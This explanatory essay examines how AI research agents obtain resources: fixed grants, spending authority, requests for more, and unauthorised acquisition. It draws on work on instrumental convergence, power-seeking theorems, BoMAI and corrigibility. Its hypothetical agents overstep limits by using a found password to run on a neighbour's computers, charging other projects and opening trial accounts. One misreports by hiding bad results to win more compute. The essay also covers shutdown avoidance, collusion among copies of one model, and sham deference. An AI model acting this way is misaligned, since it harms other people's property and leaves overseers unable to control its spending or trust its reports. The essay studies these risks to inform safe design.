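# Granted Resource Budgets and Autonomous Resource Acquisition for AI Research Agents

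## What is the difference between giving a research agent resources and letting it acquire them?

A research agent is an AI system that chooses, runs and interprets experiments over many steps towards a scientific goal. Like a human scientist, it needs money, materials, computing power and time on instruments. The people it works for can supply these, usually with a limit, or the agent can acquire them itself. The agent may end up with the same resources either way, but the two arrangements differ in who decides how much it may use and who can take the resources back.

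*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), discusses a well-known worry about very capable AI through an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient, and pointed out that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or covering the land with robotic laboratories.

### From experimental need to acquisition

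The argument behind such examples has four steps.

1. Thought alone cannot solve some problems. Solving them takes experiments.
2. Experiments take resources.
3. Solving these problems therefore takes resources.
4. A sufficiently capable solver will therefore acquire resources.

The first three steps hold for most of natural science, although calculation can go further than one might expect. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Engineers still had to build and test the engines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wants forecasters to be similarly specific about future inventions. They would name a technology, state how capable the AI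 systems are and what physical equipment they can operate, and then estimate the time or resources needed, because knowing that the systems are clever does not settle how hard the technology is to develop.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. The work in step 3 requires only that somebody make an instrument, a computer and some chemicals available, regardless of who obtains them or controls them afterwards. For example, astronomers need telescopes, but most of them apply to a committee for a few nights on one that an observatory owns.

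The argument needs another premise to reach step 4. One candidate is that nobody will supply enough resources, so the solver must acquire them itself or fail. Funders can make that premise false by supplying enough. The other is that a capable agent will seek control over resources even when its supply is adequate. The usual support for this is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals are likely to seek some of the same means, including resources. That thesis may be true, but it is about what agents pursue, and the need for experiments doesn't support it.

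The principal is the person or organisation that the agent works for and that may authorise its use of resources. A resource budget is a stated limit on the money, compute (computing power), time, materials or experiments that the agent may use for a task. A provisioning channel is a controlled route through which the agent receives resources, such as a laboratory interface or a metered account. Spending authority is permission to choose and buy resources for a stated purpose, up to a ceiling. Autonomous acquisition means getting resources, or control over them, that no principal has authorised. "Autonomous" refers here to the missing authorisation, so an agent that orders solvent within its limits while no one is supervising it is not acquiring resources autonomously.

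### Four arrangements

Suppose an agent working for a university chemistry group is looking for a better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. The agent runs a campaign, a series of experiments in which each round's results guide the next. It needs time on an instrument that analyses the reaction's products, 200 GPU-hours for simulations (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor), and $5,000 of reagents, the chemicals used in the experiments. The group can provide these resources in three ways, but the agent can also get them without going through the group.

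| Arrangement | Who authorises | Who holds the account or equipment | Limit | Can access be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant | The principal, before work starts | The principal | Set amounts of named resources | Yes, for whatever remains unused |
| Spending authority | The principal sets the terms; the agent picks the purchases | The principal | A ceiling and a stated purpose | Yes, apart from orders already placed |
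| Request for more | The principal, case by case | The principal | The old limit, until the principal raises it | Yes, and the principal can refuse at the outset |
| Autonomous acquisition | No principal | The agent, or an outsider who has not agreed | Whatever the agent can reach | Only if someone finds out and has power over the source |

Under a fixed grant, the research group books the instrument, opens a computing account capped at 200 GPU-hours, and buys $5,000 of reagents from a list it has already drawn up. The agent decides which experiments to run but buys nothing. If the instrument is in a self-driving laboratory, where software selects experiments and automated equipment carries them out, the agent would direct a lot of machinery without being able to keep any of it. The drawback of a fixed grant is that the agent cannot follow up on results that call for unlisted materials, such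 as a ruthenium compound suggested by the tenth round of experiments.

With spending authority, the agent can order the compound from a supplier of its choice, and the supplier bills the university. In everyday speech the agent has acquired something, but it is still on a budget because it bought the compound on the university's account, under the university's ceiling and for the group's stated purpose. A payment system can enforce the ceiling by refusing an order that would take the total to $5,001, but judging whether an order serves the catalyst search takes someone who knows some chemistry.

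Now suppose the agent has used its 200 GPU-hours, reports that three candidates remain, and asks for 100 more. The account stays closed until the group answers. The agent can only ask for more resources, and the group can refuse, no matter how useful they would be.

Autonomous acquisition can involve the same quantities as a grant. The agent runs its extra 100 hours on a neighbouring group's idle machines, using a password it found in a shared file, or it charges the ruthenium compound to somebody else's project. The chemistry may be just as good, but the agent's own group cannot close an account it doesn't know about, and the neighbours have lost something without agreeing to it. The difference does not depend on the amount, since a principal can grant a billion dollars and an agent can take a single GPU-hour without permission. The amount does affect how much damage a bad decision can do,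 whether or not the resources were granted.

### Hard cases

**Supplied compute for another purpose.** The agent finishes its simulations in 170 GPU-hours and uses the remaining 30 to train a model for an unrelated project. The total stays at 200 and the bill does not change, but the group approved those hours for the catalyst. Nobody has authorised the new use, so it counts as autonomous acquisition. Spending the 30 hours on software that speeds up later simulations would be harder to classify, because few statements of purpose are precise enough to settle such a case. When in doubt, the agent can ask, which makes the use an ordinary request. Drexler expects cost pressure to eliminate most off-task work, since a competitive system must deliver its results within fixed limits on time and resources. That seems right for tight budgets, but a generous grant for a hard problem leaves more slack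 and weakens the pressure.

Drexler observes that AI systems typically gain resources by selling useful services, or else by theft or fraud. Suppose the agent sells some of its predictions to a company for $2,000. The company paid willingly, so this is not theft, but it was paying for predictions and has no authority to enlarge the agent's budget. If the money goes into the university's account and the group decides whether to add it to the campaign, the agent is still on a budget. If the agent keeps the money and spends it, the agent has acquired it autonomously. A $5,000 limit on *net* spending would let the agent spend $7,000 after this one sale, and an agent that trades well could keep raising its spending indefinitely. Earnings would not raise a limit on *total* spending.

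Even when a resource is free, an agent needs permission from both the resource's owner and its own principal, the person or group it works for. The owners of an open database of crystal structures offer it to everyone, and a group that sets an agent to work on catalysts would ordinarily expect it to look there. Opening fifty free trial accounts with a cloud provider to get another 200 GPU-hours would lack both permissions, because the provider offers one trial per customer and the group hasn't approved the accounts. The principal can give its permission in general terms, for example by allowing any public database but no new accounts.

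Suppose an agent asks its group leader for 100 more GPU-hours and describes the remaining candidates as promising, but leaves out that its latest simulations went badly. The leader approves. As the principal, the leader formally decided the request, but did so believing the search was promising when the omitted results suggested otherwise. It makes sense to treat the approval as void if the agent hid or distorted facts that would have changed the answer. An approval based on an honest forecast still stands if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

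Drexler's discussion of AI advisers helps to explain why misleading requests might arise without anyone intending them. Let *p* be the probability that the principal approves a request and *v* the value of the work if it goes ahead. A system that developers optimise for overall results will tend to maximise *p* × *v*. Suppose *v* is 10, and an honest account gives *p* = 0.5 while a rosier one gives *p* = 0.9. The rosier account raises the score from 5 to 9, although the work is no better. Drexler's remedy is to optimise for results *on condition that* the client takes the advice, which means scoring *v* alone. Both accounts then score 10, so distorting the account doesn't raise the score. He warns that where developers compete for demand, systems that produce appealing messages may win anyway. The remedy is also difficult to apply in practice, because a developer learns how the extra work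 turned out only when a request was approved.

### When permission is only formal

An agent can gain control of a decision that formally belongs to someone else by making misleading requests, but it can also do so without saying anything false. If the group leader receives forty requests a week, reads a summary that the agent wrote, and clicks "approve" on each, then the agent decides what the group buys, even though the leader has signed off on every purchase. An observer could predict the group's spending without considering the leader.

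A leader's approval limits an agent only if the leader would refuse a bad request. If the leader approves good and bad requests at the same rate, approval is no evidence that a request is good, and the agent in effect sets its own limit. Refusal must also take effect, because an agent that administers the computing account can go ahead after the leader says no. The leader also needs some facts that the agent did not write. One source is a ledger, a record of orders, costs and results kept where the agent cannot alter it.

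The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), expects strong pressure for real human control to become nominal. He argues that once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI system's strategic advice, efficiency gives the company a reason to do without the chief executive, and the systems may end up with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous, but Drexler is more hopeful in his own report that it won't happen. He distinguishes fast tactical decisions, where competition may force people to hand over control, from strategic ones, where people have time to compare options and good reason to keep their authority, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

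Research spending falls on both sides of Drexler's distinction. A group leader will probably want to keep the slow decisions, such as which reaction to study and whether to continue after a bad month. A $300 reagent order is small, frequent and dull, and people are likely to stop reading such requests first. Giving the agent authority to spend on these orders is arguably more honest than requiring approval for each one, because it makes clear that the agent chooses the purchases while people set the spending limit and purpose.

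### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's case for fixed limits is part of a larger account of advanced AI. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as the single superintelligent agent with open-ended goals that writers on AI risk had mostly pictured. These services are a large and growing collection of systems that perform tasks for clients and can together do whatever a general intelligence could do, including developing new services. Drexler writes that they typically aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) had stressed that services can include agents. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts while providing a service within limits.

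Drexler's reasoning starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler infers that a highly intelligent machine could have a goal that ends when its task ends, whereas people often cite the thesis to show that such a machine could have a terrible goal. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and more intelligence would not give it one. Gathering resources for the distant future is a waste for a task like that, and developers who try to limit resource use will select against it. This conclusion holds only if the task is bounded and training penalizes the system for using resources.

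Somebody must still provide the resources a task needs. Drexler lists this as a separate task from performing the service, limited in scope and duration like the rest. He applies this to Soares's cancer example. In biomedical research, some people develop techniques and run experiments, others allocate resources and manage projects, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the whole. AI systems could take on much of the technical and managerial work without any one of them having both the goal of curing cancer and the use of the world's laboratories to pursue it. Drexler also notes that law and institutional rules typically already require human oversight in some areas, including resource investment.

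Drexler's later writings extend the pattern to very large undertakings. His notes on what he calls the open agency model use building a factory and developing a drug as examples. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out tasks that come with schedules, budgets and means of accountability. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this with how human institutions reach the Moon: operational units carry out "bounded tasks with defined scopes and budgets" while others plan, choose and monitor. In the catalyst search, one system might propose several campaigns and another look for flaws in them. After the group picked one, a third system would receive 200 GPU-hours for simulations and a fourth would run the instrument. None would be entitled to resources the others left unspent.

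Drexler expects the pursuit of resources to continue. The *Framework* grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and might get round constraints to do so. The 2019 report expects human organisations that use AI services to keep pursuing resources eagerly. A university may compete fiercely for funds and then give its research agent a strict budget. The university, as the principal, then acquires the resources, and contract law, auditors and funding bodies already have some control over how it does so.

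#### The objection from general-purpose models

Ngo's criticism of the 2019 report was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks do not divide cleanly between services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. If many services need the same faculties, building those faculties once takes less work. Some system also has to coordinate the services. To allocate them across a long project, it needs broad knowledge and a long horizon, so it may lack the bounds that made its components safe.

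The development of AI since then has strengthened part of this case. Developers now train one large model on broad data and adapt it to many tasks, such as translation, programming and chemistry, which makes building a separate narrow system for each task look inefficient. Research seems especially hard to divide into separate tasks, because a surprising measurement in the tenth round of experiments can change the purpose of the first nine. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler says little about the circumstances in which people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful non-agentic systems. A long series of experiments is plausibly one of those circumstances.

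On the other hand, Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. Both judgements can be right, since a few general models can power a very large number of services. Drexler replies that the open agency model describes roles and relationships, and that one large, highly capable model could in principle fill any or all of the roles. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) writes that the systems that act should have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability".

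This reply saves the budgets, I think it is fair to say, at the price of the narrowness.

A commenter on *The open agency model* made the related criticism that people can also put time and budget limits on a single unified agent. A budget is part of the arrangement between agent and principal, and it does not depend on the agent being a specialist.

The narrow skills of specialized AI systems provided a second safeguard against resource acquisition. Drexler remarked in 2019 that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, and a narrow system for planning chemical syntheses likewise could not have opened a cloud account. A general model may be able to open one, so a limit on its resources has to hold against an agent with the skills to get round it. Separate roles also give less protection when copies of one model fill them. Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion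 easier includes similarity among the actors, such as shared histories and objectives. If a chemistry group has one copy of a model propose purchases and another copy approve them, it may have much less of a check on its spending than the division of roles suggests.

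## Why might an agent with an adequate budget still seek more?

Suppose the chemistry group has given its agent everything a competent chemist would ask for. Any reason the agent still has to take more must come from its goal, because a budget that satisfies the principal may not be enough to fully achieve the goal.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

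*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals (the things agents value for their own sake). For example, more computing power could help both an agent looking for a catalyst and one trying to prove a theorem. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge the agent feels. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns but file them anyway to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

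The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom lists reasons even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped: it may have no use for the technology, developing it may take too many resources, or one of its final values may forbid it. The same reasons could stop a research agent from taking resources.

### What further experiments are worth

Suppose each experiment in the catalyst search has a 0.02 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that *n* experiments all fail is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

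| Experiments | Chance of at least one success | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.7% | |
| 200 | 98.2% | 11.5 points |
| 400 | 99.97% | 1.7 points |

The group may reasonably think that 100 experiments are enough. However, an agent that values only success still benefits from every additional experiment, because 0.98ⁿ never reaches zero. The benefits soon become tiny, but the agent values nothing else that would give it a reason to stop.

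Now suppose success is worth 1 and each experiment reduces the total by 0.001. A batch of *n* experiments is then worth 1 − 0.98ⁿ − 0.001*n*. The *n*th experiment helps only if it succeeds and all the earlier ones fail, so it adds 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹. This is slightly more than 0.001 for the 149th experiment and slightly less for the 150th. The agent should therefore order 149 and accept a 4.9% chance of failure. If the group had granted it 200, it would return 51.

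That answer assumes that the agent orders the whole batch in advance. If it sees each result before it runs the next experiment, it can stop at the first success, which comes after 50 experiments on average. But an agent that keeps failing never reaches a point where it should stop, because the next experiment still has a 0.02 chance of success and still costs 0.001, whether it follows 149 failures or a thousand. In practice, a long run of failures would make a sensible agent doubt the 0.02 estimate. If it had started with even odds that no such catalyst exists, it would give up after 146 failures.

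An agent may also seek more when its score counts only some of the resources it uses. If only experiments billed to its group lower the score, an hour on a neighbour's instrument carries no penalty. The penalty meant to restrain the agent then gives it a reason to prefer the neighbour's instrument to its own group's.

#### Finite tasks

An agent may keep seeking resources even when its task has a definite end. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check the count and the specification again and again, and acquire more resources for further checks. Each test is worth much less than the one before, but the agent will go on testing as long as testing has no downside for it and no other action has a higher expected value. Similarly, an agent told to "find one good catalyst" has to deliver only one, but the instruction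 doesn't limit how much work it may do to be sure that the catalyst is good. This is why Drexler's bounded services need limits on resources as well as short tasks.

An agent that cares less about the future will not necessarily seek fewer resources either. It puts a low value on resources it would gain much later, but Bostrom notes that it gives equally little weight to what it would have to give up later to get them.

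### A model of an agent that takes resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. Its model universe consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource, along with energy and matter, because a machine also makes new actions possible. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and the agent picks the feasible strategy that gives the highest total.

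An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility stays the same whatever happens there. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that preserves the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Solar panels are the intended example, because they eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region but can extract more resources from it than it spends, using only resources that its best plan leaves idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one optimal strategy then takes resources from the region, though another that leaves the region alone may be just as good. If the region's resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This is also true of an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere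 is larger than the most that the region's state can matter to it.

A budget can affect the value of *u*. If a grant already allows the best possible result, more resources cannot improve on it, and the stronger theorem does not apply. When success is uncertain, however, few grants are adequate in this sense. The model includes no randomness, but the chance of finding a catalyst can stand in for the value of the outcome. With 100 granted experiments, *u* is 0.867. If the neighbours' idle instrument allows another 100, the agent can reach 0.982, a gain of 0.115. The agent will therefore take the instrument if it places a value of 0.05 on leaving it alone, but not if it places a value of 0.2 on doing so. If the group grants 200 experiments instead, another 200 would add only 0.017, so even a small value on leaving the instrument alone would be enough to stop the agent from taking it.

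In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. It aims to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to flip, it burns almost every bit in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, it flips the 0s to 1s or burns them. Both kinds of region change, which is bad for anyone who lives there and wants something else.

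#### The cancer example

The paper also returns to Soares's cancer-curing system, which might build more robotic laboratories and kidnap people as test subjects. In the model, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more resources than taking them would, whereas some critics had argued that advanced systems would prefer to trade. If the agent became powerful enough to cover the land with laboratories and nobody could stop it, it would do so unless its utility function gave it a reason not to.

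Other critics had argued that space contains so many resources that an AI system would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a maximiser would use both the asteroid belt and the biosphere. It would spare the biosphere only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they consider implausible because a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

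#### The model's assumptions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their proofs are simple, so the conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. They assume the agent finds the best feasible strategy, which they say practically amounts to omniscience. A real system might never think of the strategy that would strip a region of its resources. The agent's utility in the model depends only on final states, so it cannot value having had permission along the way unless the final state records it. Regions also affect each other only through the agent's resources, so neighbours who notice a theft in one region cannot complain to the agent's principal in another. In a university, neighbours would complain, and the principal might end the project.

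Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that developers should either avoid building powerful systems that maximise a utility function, or choose a utility function that gives the system the right incentives for how it treats places where people live.

### What is true of most goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what optimal behaviour looks like across many goals. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total reward.

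They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V\**(*s*, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can earn starting from there, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer change its current state. The factor in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, because it can choose the larger of two random numbers.

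Turner and colleagues determine what holds for "most" goals by rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counting the arrangements that favour each action. Under certain conditions, if one action leads to a copy of all the options that another offers, plus others, at least as many arrangements favour the action with more options. For agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, the theorems also imply a tendency to avoid shutdown, which designers often represent as a state with no exit. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's own scoring.

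The theorems therefore suggest that agents with many different goals would do better if their campaigns continued. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents accumulate resources when they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and they acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They also point out that a real agent's reward function is not arbitrary, because designers try to choose a good one.

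### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims. The first, *goal realization*, is that certain things, such as resources, would improve an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, *goal pursuit*, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

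The catalyst calculation has the same gap. It shows that extra experiments would be useful, but unless the agent cares only about success, that doesn't mean it will take them.

Thorstad also doubts that counting rearranged rewards tells us much about trained systems. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a mugger, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues' model leaves out training and the learning of values, which determine how likely each arrangement is.

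His other example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, then by the same theorem, the agent would tend to go there. Designers could then avoid the shutdown problem by offering agents a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, the number of available states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

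As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about research agents. It suggests that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it does not show what an agent will do late in a campaign when it finds a password for an idle computer. Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes produce goals that developers did not intend. He argues mainly against the claim that such agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but an agent needs much less motivation to take a few GPU-hours. The best way to find out how often agents do this is to observe them.

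### When the thesis predicts behaviour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examined what rational agents would choose if their desires were selected at random. He found some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving their existing desires, but he doubts that there is a bias towards seeking power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on rather specific assumptions, and tries to find a more general truth behind the theorems. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a random process that favours no outcome in advance. He measures the agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

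Tarsney proves that the random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some additional ones. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power roughly fit this description because they help with almost any aim, though he admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

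Most real choices involve trade-offs, so which option an agent prefers depends on its goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers A, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses this kind of example to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

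He expects the thesis to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or pursuing it would require great sacrifice. In a world where many actors hold power and check one another, we may learn relatively little from the thesis.

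An agent with an adequate budget has less reason to take more because it already has a good chance of success. Suppose an agent that takes extra experiments gets caught with probability *p*, and that getting caught ends the campaign and cancels its results. If the agent's chance of success is 0.867 with the 100 experiments the group has granted and 0.982 with 100 more, taking the extra experiments improves its chance only if (1 − *p*) × 0.982 is greater than 0.867, so *p* must be below about 11.7%. If the group has granted 200 and the agent can take another 200, *p* must be below about 1.7%. With a larger grant, even a modest chance of detection is therefore enough to deter an agent that cares only about success. The larger grant would do less to deter an agent that could escape detection or prevent the group from stopping it.

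Tarsney does not claim that real agents will have anything like random goals. Their training might make them averse to seeking power, or give them goals so close to ours that any power they gained would be harmless.

### Boxed Myopic AI

Some designs try to remove the incentive to seek more. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It is a reinforcement learner, meaning it learns to choose actions that bring it reward.

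1. A human operator enters a sealed room containing the computer and starts an episode with a fixed number of steps.
2. At each step the agent prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximise its total reward in the current episode. It gives no weight to rewards in later episodes.
4. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode first and records a reward of 0 for each remaining step.
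5. The operator can then leave and act on what the agent wrote.

Anything the agent causes outside the room happens after it has received all the rewards it cares about. Taking over a computing centre next week cannot raise today's score, so even an extremely capable agent would have no reason to do so. It would seek power only inside the room, if at all.

However, the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number stored in the computer's memory, since the two have always matched so far. If it believed the latter, it might trick the operator into doing something outside the room that later changed the stored number. Cohen and colleagues address this by penalising explanations of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. The agent gives an explanation that needs *ℓ* units of memory an initial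 weight proportional to β^*ℓ*, where β is between 0 and 1. An explanation in which the outside world stands still until the door opens has to keep track only of the room, so it should need less memory and start with more weight.

They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only explanations that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns.

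These results depend on several assumptions. The explanations of the world that the agent considers must include the true one, which requires so many possibilities that no real computer could run the algorithm. Accurate explanations that give the agent a reason to influence the outside world must need more memory than a correct explanation that does not. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that successful game-playing agents use more memory in larger environments, but that evidence is suggestive at best. The results also assume that nobody tampers with the computer and that the room stays sealed.

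The safety guarantee also applies only in the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result, gives only an informal argument for the period before that. The argument is that the agent should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that this belief would be enough to make it unambitious. The agent's answers may still be wrong, since an operator who cannot tell a correct solution from a convincing one will reward both.

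### Deference to the principal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose changing what the agent values instead of confining it. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, modify it or shut it down. They would train large general-purpose models so that their one overriding objective is to help their principal guide, correct and control them. Such a model would acquire resources "only as directed by and for the principal".

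In one example, an agent notices that it is using more resources than it needs. Its principal can use saved resources later but cannot recover those already used, so cutting back is the cautious choice. The agent thinks it can drop to 80% of its current consumption without much loss. Dropping to 45% would make it sluggish, less intelligent, and less useful to its principal. It asks the principal how far to cut. An agent like this would treat the end of its catalyst budget as a reason to report back.

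The example also shows that even a deferential agent can have a reason to want more computing power, since a more intelligent agent may be easier for its principal to direct. The safeguard is that the agent leaves the decision to its principal. Training would have to make that habit hold even when the agent was sure that more power would help.

Potham and Harms suggest several training methods, along with tests on models of different sizes, but they report no results, so their proposal does not show that training will make an agent deferential. They criticise current methods for teaching models to look aligned instead of being aligned, but their own method could likewise produce an agent that only appears deferential and asks permission when it expects someone to check. BoMAI's safety argument does not rely on good character, since an agent that cared only about its reward would still have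 nothing to gain outside the room. But a deferential agent could work in an ordinary laboratory, which BoMAI cannot do.

### Experiments outside the room

Suppose BoMAI orders a chemical reaction, receives the result three days later, and is then rewarded by the operator, all within one episode. The agent's reward now depends on events outside the room. A faster instrument, more reagents or control over the laboratory's data could all raise it, so the agent again has an incentive to acquire resources. The memory penalty also stops working, because explanations of the agent's rewards that ignore what happens in the laboratory during the episode are no longer accurate enough.

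The group could instead run the experiments between episodes. The agent would propose an experiment and receive its reward, then the operator would leave the room so that staff could run it. The results would be available in the next episode. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which an operator gives BoMAI data about cancer and asks it to propose research. The agent would still have no reason to seek power outside the room. But the operator would have to judge each proposal before knowing whether it worked, which rewards proposals that sound promising. The agent would also have no reason to suggest an experiment in round three that would pay off only in round ten, unless the operator would recognise its value immediately.

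Another option is to put a self-driving laboratory, with all its supplies, inside the sealed room. This might work if no deliveries, messages or repair crews came in or out during an episode, because the room would physically limit the agent to a fixed grant. But the operator would have to stay inside until the results came in, which would take three weeks for a three-week test of a catalyst's stability, and the agent might still seek control over everything in the room.

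A deferential agent could work without enforced limits, but it would need a principal who was available and paying attention. Potham and Harms want such agents to ask for advice before irreversible steps. Laboratory work involves many of these, since every reaction uses up its ingredients, and asking each time would be very slow. The group could let the agent spend on routine reactions without asking and have it ask only about unusual ones, if it could tell the difference.

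Deference also doesn't protect people other than the principal. If the group leader told the agent to use the neighbours' computers without asking them, a purely deferential agent would do it. Potham and Harms therefore call for audits, legal liability for principals, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions no matter who orders them.

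## What have agents achieved with laboratories supplied by others?

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had found a cheaper way to make a protein, using Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. The arrangement was close to a fixed grant. Ginkgo owned the robots, its staff stocked the chemicals, and GPT-5 could send the laboratory only one kind of order, a plan for a plate of chemical mixtures. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the arrangement in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

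They wanted to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Staff break open bacteria and keep the extract, called lysate, which still contains the machinery that builds proteins. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, a source of energy, salts and other chemicals. The ingredients are expensive and interact in ways that are hard to predict.

### From a design to data

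Each round had four stages.

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, with four wells for each, and the other wells held reference samples and controls.
2. Software checked each design against a fixed format, written with Pydantic, a programming library for validating data. It rejected designs that broke the rules on layout, controls, repeats, available chemicals or permitted volumes. Because some designs failed, the team generated twice as many as it needed.
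3. Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots. The robots dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plates at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein was a green fluorescent one, so a brighter well contained more protein.
4. Software sent the yields back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

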